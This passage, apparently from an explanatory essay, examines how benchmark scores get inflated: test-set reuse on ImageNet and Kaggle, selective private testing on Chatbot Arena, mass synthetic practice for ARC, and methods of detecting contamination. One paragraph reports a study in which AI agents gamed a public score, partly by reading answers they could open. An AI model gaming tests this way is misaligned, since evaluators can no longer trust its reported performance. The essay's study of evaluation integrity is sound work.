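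A team with many accounts can get around a Ladder that tracks each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, in that case, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Neither remedy makes a small test more precise. Even for 1,000 systems fixed in advance, a test needs about 2,100 tasks to guarantee a margin of 5 points.

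### Less damage than feared

By the late 2010s, researchers had good reason to worry about overfitting to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs many of them used to compare image classifiers. They had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Many had also tuned their models on those images.

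In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set to check whether existing models would be as accurate on new images. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions that the makers of the original set had used. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

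At first sight this confirms the worry. But such a fall has three possible parts:

fall in accuracy = effect of reusing the old test + difference between the old and new distributions + sampling error

With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about 1 point, so it explains little of the fall in ImageNet accuracy. To tell whether the rest came from overfitting to the old test images or from differences in the new ones, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newest models fell least, although they came after the most tuning and so should have fallen furthest if researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images. AlexNet, the oldest neural network in the ImageNet comparison, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new tests. Across all the models, each extra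 point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

The drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test probably came from a difference between its distribution and the old test's. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how often the workers had picked the photographs as examples of their class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test with the version closest to the original procedure, and 2.1 points higher with the photographs picked most often. Changing this detail of the selection moved average accuracy by about 14 points, more than the spread among nearly all the neural networks in the study. Even a careful attempt to sample from the same distribution did not quite succeed, which is a strong reason not to generalise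 too far from a held-out score. The experiment also couldn't rule out that reuse of the old test had raised every model's score by the same amount.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of matching distributions by using data from 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle normally splits a hidden test set at random into two parts. It shows teams their scores on one part during the contest and ranks them on the other at the end. If teams have fitted their systems to the first part, their scores should be lower on the second.

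Repeated submissions mostly did not inflate test scores in the 34 Kaggle contests scored by simple accuracy. The average gap between scores on the public test data, which entrants saw during the contest, and the private test data, which was held back until the end, was usually within 2 points, and went in each direction about equally often. Five contests had larger gaps. In one of them the split was not properly random, and the others had very small test sets or, in one case, about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The best 10% of entries showed some signs of real overfitting, but typically less than 1 point. One of the 34 contests received 35,247 submissions.

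In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and deliberately used the test set to choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), which textbooks forbid. This raised average scores by between about 0.1 and 2.8 points, usually less than the variation between repeated runs. The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned this way, but when only one was, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. A small bias can therefore change the order of closely matched models if only one of them has it.

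Several things may explain why reuse does less damage than the theory allows. Researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect using the Ladder. The models they try also tend to make similar mistakes, so there are fewer truly different entries than submissions. Tests with many possible answers per question are harder to exploit, because a random guess is seldom right and its score reveals little about the correct answers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reviews this work and stresses that how people use a test set matters as well as how often.

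These results are only partly reassuring. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Most of the contests they studied involved people rather than programs built to raise a score. Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random settings for each model in each run, and they warn that a search that learns from its earlier results could overfit more.

AI agents can search much harder for a high score. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to raise a public score on small prediction tasks. One task had coin flips for labels, so there was nothing to learn. Language-model judges ruled that agents had cheated in about 16% of cases on this task. In those cases, the public score was typically 25 points above the score on a hidden set. Some of that gap came from agents reading the public answers, which they could open, so it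 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of repeated scoring.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions, so it might seem safe from benchmark overfitting. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, showed that a developer could still gain by choosing which results to reveal. The Arena let a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's rating. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by around 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of that size means winning about 64% of head-to-head votes. The researchers then entered several versions of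 their own models in the real Arena and found that even a few could bring a large gain, including when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

The gain from identical versions is pure luck, as with the 1,000 teams above, and would disappear if the site rated the winner again from scratch. Versions that differ may bring a more lasting gain. One might be better at pleasing Arena visitors without being more accurate or useful elsewhere, and a second round of voting would not reveal that. Some companies also had more opportunity to learn what visitors like. Singh and colleagues, whom *Why machines will still not rule the world* quotes, found that the Arena showed closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The companies behind the closed models therefore collected more data from the Arena.

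These findings don't contradict the Kaggle study, because Kaggle gave every team the same rules and decided the result on data that no team had received scores for. The Arena did neither, and readers of its rankings couldn't tell how many versions were tested for each entry.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 tasks

The private test set of the first ARC was much smaller than the tests on which reuse had proved fairly harmless. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the set's 100 tasks had not changed since 2019. All four competitions up to 2024 had used them for their running leaderboards, and contestants had received on the order of 10,000 scores.

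A team can learn from its scores what kinds of task are in the hidden set, although random guessing would have achieved nothing, because a random grid is almost never right. Suppose a team adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns and its score on 100 hidden tasks goes from 30% to 32%. It now has reason to think that about two of the tasks involve symmetry, so it keeps the routine. If a routine for counting objects adds nothing, the team drops it. After a few hundred such decisions, the program may suit those 100 tasks better than it would suit 100 others, even though nobody on the team has seen them.

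Chollet and colleagues call this a significant risk but do not estimate how many points it added. Hoeffding's margin is too wide to give a useful estimate. It is already 25 points for 10,000 systems fixed in advance and tested on 100 tasks, and these systems were not fixed in advance. The true effect was probably much smaller, since many entries were minor variations on each other.

For a separate leaderboard open to commercial models, ARC Prize compared each system's score on the 100 semi-private tasks with its score on 400 public evaluation tasks, and treated a difference of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting. One system, by Akyürek and colleagues, scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. With two random samples of these sizes, luck alone would keep the gap within about 11 points 95% of the time, so a 15-point gap is probably not just luck. But a difference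 in difficulty between the sets, rather than overfitting, may explain it. Chollet and colleagues say that ARC's evaluation sets seem to differ in difficulty for people, and the ImageNet experiment showed how much the choice of items can affect scores.

One proposal is to use larger test sets, one for scores during a competition and another for the final result. Kaggle usually does this, and it works as long as the organisers use the final set sparingly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one after each round of a benchmark. Organisers can also limit how often developers run a test. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list unlimited runs among the serious threats to a benchmark's useful life. They estimate, using expert judgement, that restricting evaluation on demand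 reduces the likelihood of this failure by 70%.

### Secret tasks of a familiar kind

All of these measures protect the answers, but they don't make the hidden tasks a different kind of task from the public ones. The adding model that never learned to carry would still score 100% on ten thousand hidden sums, with a tiny margin of error, if none required carrying.

In ARC's 2020 competition, keeping the test tasks secret did not stop brute-force search from solving many of them. The winning search solved only about 20% of the private tasks, but the teams together solved 49%, all by searching through combinations of simple operations in much the same way. They had only the public tasks and their leaderboard scores to guide their choice of operations. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the benchmark was too easy to solve by brute force to be good evidence of general intelligence.

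People also want a held-out set both to detect overfitting to the public tasks and to show how a model handles new ones, and these aims conflict. To detect overfitting, the hidden tasks should match the public ones as closely as possible, because otherwise a gap between the scores could reflect a difference in difficulty. But the closer the match, the more a model can gain from practice on tasks like the public ones, and the less its hidden score shows about how it handles anything new. ARC Prize could write 10,000 more private tasks in the same style and let each model attempt them once. This would measure very precisely how well the model solves puzzles in that style, but a model that had trained on a dense enough sample of similar puzzles could score highly by recognising the rules.

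## How training on masses of similar tasks raises a score

ARC Prize has published 1,000 training tasks for the second version of ARC. People designed them by hand, and 1,000 tasks can't cover everything a puzzle-writer might think of. A developer who wants a denser sample can have a model write more, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method. A model generates new tasks like those on the test and tries to solve them. A verifier, a program or model that checks solutions, picks out the correct ones. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind those solutions and repeats the process, up to millions of tasks.

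ARC Prize believes that the leading reasoning models have had this kind of practice for the first two versions of ARC. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code unprompted, but this doesn't show how much practice raised the scores. The claim that practice raised them therefore depends mostly on how the mechanism works and on experiments with smaller models.

### One round of the loop

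Suppose a model writes a short program that drops every coloured cell to the bottom of its column. A computer runs the program on six random grids, producing six input-output pairs whose outputs are certain to be correct. Five pairs become the puzzle's examples and the sixth becomes its question. The model then attempts the puzzle 20 times without access to the program, and a verifier compares each answer with the known output, cell by cell. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64%. Training on the reasoning from a successful attempt makes the model more likely to think of falling cells early the next time.

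Training on many puzzles teaches the model to quickly apply methods it once found only through slow search. This doesn't require anyone to write out solutions. But the model learns nothing from tasks it never solves and little from tasks it always solves, so the task generator has to produce harder ones as the model improves.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran one round of a similar process with ARC's own public tasks instead of generated ones. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, try 1,076 questions from the public training tasks, usually twice each, and it solved 959. They kept attempts that reached exactly the right grid, dropped those that repeated themselves or gave up, and added some successes on harder public tasks, which gave them 1,036 reasoning traces to train on.

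A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A language model later reviewed 1,144 of these successful attempts, including some from the next round, and removed 16 (1.4%) for faults such as self-contradiction or unjustified rules. This low rate helps explain why ARC suits this kind of training. A lucky guess rarely gets a whole grid right, whereas a verifier for essays or business plans would let through far more bad work.

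The reasoning in the training examples seems to matter as well as the answers. Nguyen and Trinh had earlier trained the same model on 37,201 examples, nearly all synthetic, that gave only the finished grid. The trained model scored 2.08% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, about the same as the original model when it answers without reasoning.

The generated puzzles need checking too. If a puzzle's examples fit both "turn the grid upside down" and "drop the cells", the verifier will reject a sensible answer that follows the rule the generator didn't use. Other puzzles can be solved by shortcuts, such as copying the output of an earlier example. Nguyen and Trinh wrote 12 simple shortcut programs, which solved 15.7% of the tasks from one of their early generators. A model trained on such tasks may learn the shortcuts.

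### Covering a test without seeing it

Chollet and colleagues use the term "knowledge overfitting" for a high score that comes from training on many examples from a test's domain, without any test items leaking. A held-out set reveals ordinary overfitting but not knowledge overfitting, which raises the held-out score too.

Suppose that test tasks come from 100,000 equally likely types, such as "coloured cells fall" or "complete the symmetrical pattern", and that practice tasks come at random from the same types. After n practice tasks, the expected share of types that the model has met at least once is

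1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/100,000)

Suppose also that the model solves 95% of tasks of a type it was trained on and 10% of tasks of a new type.

| Practice tasks | Types met | Expected test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 64% |
| 400,000 | 98% | 93% |

Training raises the score by 83 points, but the model still solves only 10% of tasks of an unfamiliar type. Keeping the test secret makes no difference, because the hidden tasks belong to the same 100,000 types as the training tasks. For someone who wants to know how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks, all 83 points reflect test-specific skill.

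Practice reduces the need to adapt because the model only has to identify which learned rule fits a puzzle, as with the falling cells in the earlier example. The ability to adapt, which ARC was designed to detect, also makes practice more effective. A model that can already adapt a little, as reasoning models can, needs less practice than the table suggests because a near match may be enough. If each practice task also prepared the model for four neighbouring types, 80,000 tasks would cover as much as 400,000 do in the table.

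### Rare types and combined rules

Real tasks don't come in 100,000 equally likely types, and a model may need more than one example to learn a type. If the types were equally likely, 400,000 practice tasks would include each one four times on average, but only 37% of types would appear five or more times. A model that needs five examples to learn a type would need about a million tasks to cover 97% of the types.

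Some types are also much more common than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 types make up 80% of all tasks and the rest share the other 20%. Then 10,000 practice tasks touch only 3% of the types, but those types make up about 80% of a test drawn in the same way. Going from 10,000 tasks to 400,000 raises that share only to 91%. Most of the score therefore takes relatively little practice, and the rare types take far more. ARC's makers tried to prevent these easy gains by making every task reasonably distinct from the others, but puzzle-writers still favour some ideas over others.

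Rules also combine, which makes it hard to say what counts as a type. *Continual-ARC* (2026) notes that a well-known set of programs for generating new examples of ARC's first 400 training tasks builds all 400 rules from 160 basic functions. If a rule were any sequence of three such functions, there would be about 4.1 million rules, and 400,000 random practice tasks would cover only 9% of them but use each basic function about 7,500 times. The model would then have trained on few of the test rules, even though it had practiced extensively with the functions that make up nearly all of them.

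However, counting programs overstates the variety, because different programs can do the same thing. For instance, turning a grid upside down twice is the same as leaving it alone. Nguyen and Trinh generated 89,600 differently written programs and found that 39% duplicated the behaviour of others, though most of these matched only after allowing for rotations and reflections.

A developer's generator may not produce every type of task on the test. If it can produce only half of the types, even a billion practice tasks will include none of the other half.

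### Synthetic puzzles in 2024 and 2025

The generator programs behind those 400 tasks, known as re-arc, can produce unlimited new examples of the existing rules, but no new rules. In 2024, researchers at Cornell University and other institutions created about 400,000 synthetic ARC tasks in a project called BARC. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the researchers asked a language model to write new generator programs, using existing ones as seeds. They used the tasks to train one model that writes a program for each puzzle and another that produces the output grid directly.

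NVIDIA's NVARC team won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. Its model is small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on 104,539 puzzles, which they turned into 3.26 million examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. About 90% of the material was synthetic. NVIDIA credits the win to synthetic data, further training during the test and "disciplined engineering".

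The result doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles contributed. The ARChitects, who came second with 16.53%, list synthetic data among the approaches they tried with little success. The two teams used different kinds of model and different ways of choosing an answer, so their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data.

Comparing models of the same kind is more useful. *arc tiny transformer models*, a published collection of small puzzle-solving models, includes several versions of a 50-million-parameter model trained for different lengths of time. The table shows their scores on the 400 public evaluation tasks of the first ARC, with a single answer per question.

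| Training tokens (units of text) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.75% |
| 0.5 billion | 2.6% |
| 1.1 billion | 5.1% |
| 3.0 billion | 9.0% |
| 3.4 billion | 8.5% |

Training on thirty times as many tokens raised the score twelvefold before it levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect if the training examples gradually covered more of the test, but more tokens can also mean more passes over the same puzzles, so the result doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of repetition.

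### Training during the test

The version with 3 billion tokens scored 47.75% on the same tasks when it also used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a task's own examples just before it answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second procedure generates 128 candidate answers and submits two. Even so, much of what these small systems can do appears only after test-time training.

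A program can train a model on a puzzle's own example pairs. If there are three, it hides the output of one pair and trains the model to produce it from the other two, then repeats this for each of the others. This does not require the answer to the puzzle's actual question. Three pairs are very little to train on, so most teams make more by transforming the grids.

NVARC's released system makes 128 versions of each puzzle by combining eight rotations and reflections with 16 recolourings. It trains a small set of additional weights on these versions and discards the weights before the next puzzle. The model then receives the question in 16 transformed versions, and a search collects the output grids that the model rates as likely. The system ranks grids higher if they turn up in many versions and the model also rates them as likely in further ones, and it submits the top two.

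In Nguyen and Trinh's runs, the full procedure averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set. When they removed both the test-time training and the search, and had another model choose between sampled answers, the score was 10.42%. Even after a hundred thousand practice puzzles, this model still needed to adapt during the test. A much larger model trained on millions of practice tasks might not need to.

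### Does test-time training learn anything new?

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, tested whether test-time training can teach a model a rule it has never practised. He built 14 training rules from simple operations, such as flipping a grid, shifting its cells by one place or turning them green. Seven test rules used the same operations in new ways. One shifted the cells to the right and turned them green, two steps that appeared in the training rules but never together.

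The program that came second in the 2024 ARC competition uses a small language model. He then removed this program's advantages one at a time. All the versions were trained on the 14 rules.

| Language model's original training | Rotated and reflected copies | Test-time training | Score on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% |

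The version in the last row had trained on 100,000 puzzles with eight pairs each, but these covered only 14 rules, with about 7,000 puzzles per rule. This training prepared it for very little beyond those rules.

The copies helped partly by giving the model practice on test rules that would otherwise have been new to it. No original training rule shifted cells to the left, but mirroring a shift to the right produces one that does. The score on the left-shift test rule rose from 0% without the copies to 90% with them. A developer who only wanted to make training more robust could easily have counted this gain as generalisation.

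Ouellette concludes that test-time training works mainly by bringing out what a model has already learned, and he found no good evidence that it can teach a model a truly new rule. The language model had probably met similar operations in its original training, since much computer code flips and shifts tables of numbers. This explanation fits the 40-point gain from test-time training in the first two rows. The comparison with the lower rows is less clear, because throwing away a model's original training removes everything it has learned, including any general skill at using examples, and a network that has met only 14 rules is unlikely to develop such a skill. Seven very simple test rules are also a narrow basis for a conclusion about ARC.

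### When 95,993 more tasks did not help

If practice raises scores by covering types of task, a large number of tasks of the wrong types should do little to raise them. Nguyen and Trinh's main experiment comes close to testing this. They wrote a grammar for grid rules, searched it with a program, and kept 12,000 rules that behaved differently from one another on a fixed set of trial grids. They used these rules to make 95,993 tasks, which they checked carefully for shortcuts and ambiguity. They then trained NVARC's released model further on various mixtures of these tasks, tasks from their other generators, and real tasks, and tested the resulting models on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set.

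| Further training | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 4 |
| 1,920 real task records | 31.72% | 22 |
| 1,920 real records and 95,993 synthetic tasks | 28.61% | 1 |
| 1,090 real tasks and 36,000 from another generator | 26.88% | 2 |

Training on the real records raised the score by nearly 3 points, even though they included many duplicates and covered only 1,147 different tasks. Adding synthetic tasks seems to have cancelled the gain. Scores from repeated runs of the same system have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the single run in the third row is weak evidence on its own. But Nguyen and Trinh tested six versions trained partly on synthetic tasks, and all six scored below the average for versions trained only on real tasks.

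The model did learn from the synthetic puzzles. The 36,000 tasks in the last row came from 72 short programs, about 500 tasks each. After this training, the model's accuracy on new tasks from the same 72 programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on a sample of 47 real evaluation tasks it went from 9 correct answers to 8.

This is one of the clearest measurements of knowledge overfitting on ARC-style puzzles, although Nguyen and Trinh were not looking for it. Results on the real ARC tasks show no large improvement in abstract reasoning. But if the 72 programs had been the benchmark and the 240 new tasks its private set, the benchmark's makers would have seen a 56-point gain on tasks that had never leaked, and might well have announced such an improvement.

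The synthetic tasks failed to help on ARC at least partly because they look different from it. In ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, the output grid has the same shape as the input about 70% of the time, compared with 10% in the large synthetic set. No synthetic output is larger than its input. Every synthetic input also has a key to its colours along one edge, always in the same format, so a model only has to learn to read it once. In a real ARC-AGI-2 task, any such key takes a new form.

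The experiment does not show that synthetic data is useless. NVARC's model had already trained on material that was about 90% synthetic, so any easy gains may have come before Nguyen and Trinh started. Language models generated the puzzles in that material. Because they were trained on a great deal of text about puzzles, their puzzles may resemble human-written ones more closely than a grammar's do. A developer with far more computing power could also cover many more types of puzzle.

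### The 2026 winners

In December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, up from NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal gives no details of the winners' training data, so the 91.25% isn't evidence for or against the effect of training on masses of similar tasks. The winning programs are open source, which should make that effect easier to check.

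*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, separately write and test programs for a puzzle, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. The system also records its attempts as data for further training, and one of the entries selected for ARC-AGI-2 used weights trained this way. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together, not to any single component.

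Nguyen and Trinh's best score was 56.67% with the same open model, type of hardware and time limit. How a team compresses, trains and runs a model can therefore change its score by 30 points. Teams that start from a shared model also inherit any training its developer did on ARC-like material, so a team could truthfully report that it generated no practice puzzles and still enter a model trained on many of them.

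### Solvers that start from nothing

Some systems score well above zero with hardly any practice, which rules out the strongest version of ARC Prize's claim, that practice explains all success on these tests. The best example is CompressARC, a neural network with only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, searching for the shortest description of the examples. It therefore cannot be recognising a rule it practised on other puzzles, although its designers did build some knowledge of grids into its structure. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the first ARC's evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

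Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short rules that account for the examples and uses no neural network. It solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks for less than a hundredth of a cent each. It relies on pattern-matchers for basic ideas about objects and space, so people did some of the preparation. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

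The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and scores 45% on the first ARC and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues class it as a method with no pretraining, which is true in that it never trains on general text, but it does train on a great many puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) puts the usual training at about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each. The 2025 competition's time limit allowed about 15,000 steps of 384 examples each, a hundredth as much training.

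The model also receives a label identifying each puzzle, and it learns how to use the label during training. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a released version the wrong labels without changing the grids, and its score fell from 40% to 0%. They suggest that the model uses each label to look up a stored procedure for one puzzle. This isn't contamination, because the model had not seen the answers to the test questions. But it can't work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle without first training on that puzzle's examples.

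mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, provides a rough estimate of what a modest amount of shared practice is worth. This independent developer trained a small network from scratch on public puzzles, including the examples but not the answers from the evaluation tasks. It solved 44% of the first ARC's public evaluation tasks. When the developer trained it separately on each puzzle, as CompressARC does, the score fell to about 20%. So in this system a little under half of the score needed only the puzzle itself, and the rest depended on learning from other puzzles. The developer used no puzzle generator, and suspects that recent gains by large language models mostly reflect how much synthetic ARC data their makers use. That is a guess, since those makers have not published the amounts.

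These methods all score below 14% on ARC-AGI-2. Their results show that some ARC tasks can be solved without mass practice, but not that systems scoring 85% or more reached those scores without it.

### Answers, components or a method

Training on many similar puzzles can raise a model's score in three ways. The model may store answers to particular puzzles. It may learn components that it can reuse in other puzzles, such as finding the largest object or extending a line. Or it may learn a general method, such as proposing several rules and testing each against every example. These three kinds of learning lead to different results on new tasks.

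| Test | Stored answers | Learned components | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practised puzzle, unchanged | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |
| A practised rule on new grids | Fails | Solves it | Solves it |
| A new combination of practised operations | Fails | Often solves it | Solves it |
| An operation absent from practice | Fails | Fails | Often solves it |

*PotARCin* (2026) describes a test of the second kind. The researchers chose 20 public ARC tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all of their checks, then generated many new grids that followed the same rules. The model passed about 70% of the time on average. Stored answers would have been useless on the new grids, so the model had clearly learned more than the answers. But a single correct answer had made its grasp of the rules look more reliable than it was. Part of the drop may be ordinary variation between attempts, especially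 because the researchers had chosen tasks on which the model did well the first time.

*Continual-ARC* covers the third kind. A language model practised on some of the rules built from the 160 basic functions and was then tested on other rules built from the same functions. On the study's measure of how much earlier practice helps, training the model's weights gave 0.57 for practised rules and 0.29 for the others. About half of the benefit carried over, so the model had learned something reusable. It did less well when its weights stayed fixed and it relied on saved notes and programs. Even notes from a stronger model that had solved 98% of the practice puzzles brought no measurable gain on the other rules.

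A model can learn all the components and still fail to combine them. In Ouellette's experiment, a network trained to write programs one step at a time solved 10% of the new combinations when it always took its top-ranked option. The same network solved 80% when a search let it try alternatives and gave it the result of each step. The training was identical, so the search accounts for the difference.

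That search can only combine known operations. When Ouellette added a few operations and tried the system on ARC-AGI-2's 1,000 public training tasks, its vocabulary could express the solutions to at most 18, and it solved 15. He could calculate this limit because he had chosen every operation himself. Outsiders rarely know which operations were in a large language model's training data, so they can't be sure that a puzzle belongs in the last row of the table.

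## Finding signs that a model has practised for a test

Developers rarely publish their training data, so evaluators usually have to infer from indirect evidence whether a model has practised for a test. They search for copies of test items, compare scores on public and private tasks, write new tests to match old ones, alter known items, and read the model's reasoning. None of these checks measures exactly how many points practice added, and a model can practise heavily on data that resembles the test and still pass several of them.

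### Searching the training data for copies

The most direct check is to look for the test items in the training data. The system card, or published test report, for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how Anthropic did this. Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer items, it split the text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and removed documents that shared more than 40% of these runs with a benchmark. It also removed anything with a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that some benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files.

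These methods match text, so they can miss paraphrases. For example, a test might ask, "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30. How many are left?" A training document might read, "Thirty rolls had gone by noon, out of a dozen batches of eight", and then work out that 66 remained. The two share almost no wording, but a model that learns the document can answer the test question. Anthropic found that its filters had missed rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, along with official solutions and answers written by models.

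In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filters miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 by meaning instead of wording. A program found the training items closest in meaning to each test item, and a training item counted as a "semantic duplicate" if a language model judged that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. The search covered 1% of the data from Olmo's first stage of training and all of the data from later stages. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the sampled problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

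A search by meaning also raises false alarms. Even among the pairs that the program rated most similar, between 15% and 40% were not duplicates. The figure for MBPP is also less alarming than it looks. One of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, which almost any large collection of Python code includes somewhere, and a model that learned to do this from such code has learned some programming.

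Finding real copies of test questions in a model's training data doesn't prove that they raised its score. *Section 6*, in online notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example from CharXiv, a test of reading charts from scientific papers. Most of the test's questions and answers were in the training data as text. But every model tested did better on altered versions of the questions than on the originals, so memorised answers probably added little, unless the altered versions were easier.

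Outsiders can seldom search a company's training data, but they can try to make its model recite test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes trying this on a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details out of three other models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the three reproduced the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the conversations for leaks.

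A model can learn from a test item without being able to recite it, so failure to recite is only weak evidence that the model did not train on the item. *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the same notes, explains how Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview's SWE-bench answers for memorisation. Anthropic had a Claude model compare each proposed fix with the original and estimate how likely it was to be memorised. Mythos Preview kept its lead however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect answers. Reciting memorised fixes is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but this filtering does not remove any skill that the model gained from practising on similar problems.

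Prasad and colleagues note that test content can also reach a model indirectly, through datasets that others derived from the benchmark. Suppose one company's model was trained on a benchmark, and a second company uses it to generate 50,000 practice questions. Some of these may be reworded test items. The second company has never handled the benchmark, and a text search for test items in its data will probably find nothing.

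### Comparing public and private scores

An evaluator with private tasks can look for signs of practice without seeing the training data. If a model has learned the answers to particular public tasks, it should do better on those than on private tasks of the same difficulty.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 400 public tasks and 70% of 100 private ones. The gap is 10 points, and its standard error is

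√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. A gap of two standard errors is about the size that luck alone would reach one time in 20. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small private set. With 400 private tasks, the standard error would be 3 points, and luck would be a poor explanation.

Adding more tasks would not rule out the possibility that the private ones are harder. To check, the evaluator could give both sets to people who have never seen this kind of puzzle. If these people averaged 75% on the public tasks and 69% on the private ones, difficulty would account for about 6 points of the 10-point gap. The remaining 4 points are less than one standard error, and the people's scores are uncertain too. This correction also assumes that the same tasks are hard for people and for models, which is often false.

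The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports such gaps on ARC. Poetiq, a company that builds puzzle-solving software around other companies' models, noted that many of these models do significantly worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, so it expected its own score on the first version of ARC to fall too. It thought the second version might be less affected because its sets are "more tightly calibrated". If that is right, some of the gap on the first version comes from badly matched sets.

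### Writing a new test to match the old one

If a benchmark has no private test set, researchers need new problems to check whether a model has practised for it. GSM8K had been online since 2021 when Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school mathematics problems in the same style. They reported the work in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

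People wrote all of the new problems. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The researchers then removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

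Several checks compared the new problems with the old ones from GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. With so few people, this test could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. The best control was a pair of older language models trained before GSM8K existed, which did about equally well on both sets.

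The drops of up to 8% varied between models. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some of them had memorised part of the test. But this relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops, and practice on similar problems could explain some of the rest.

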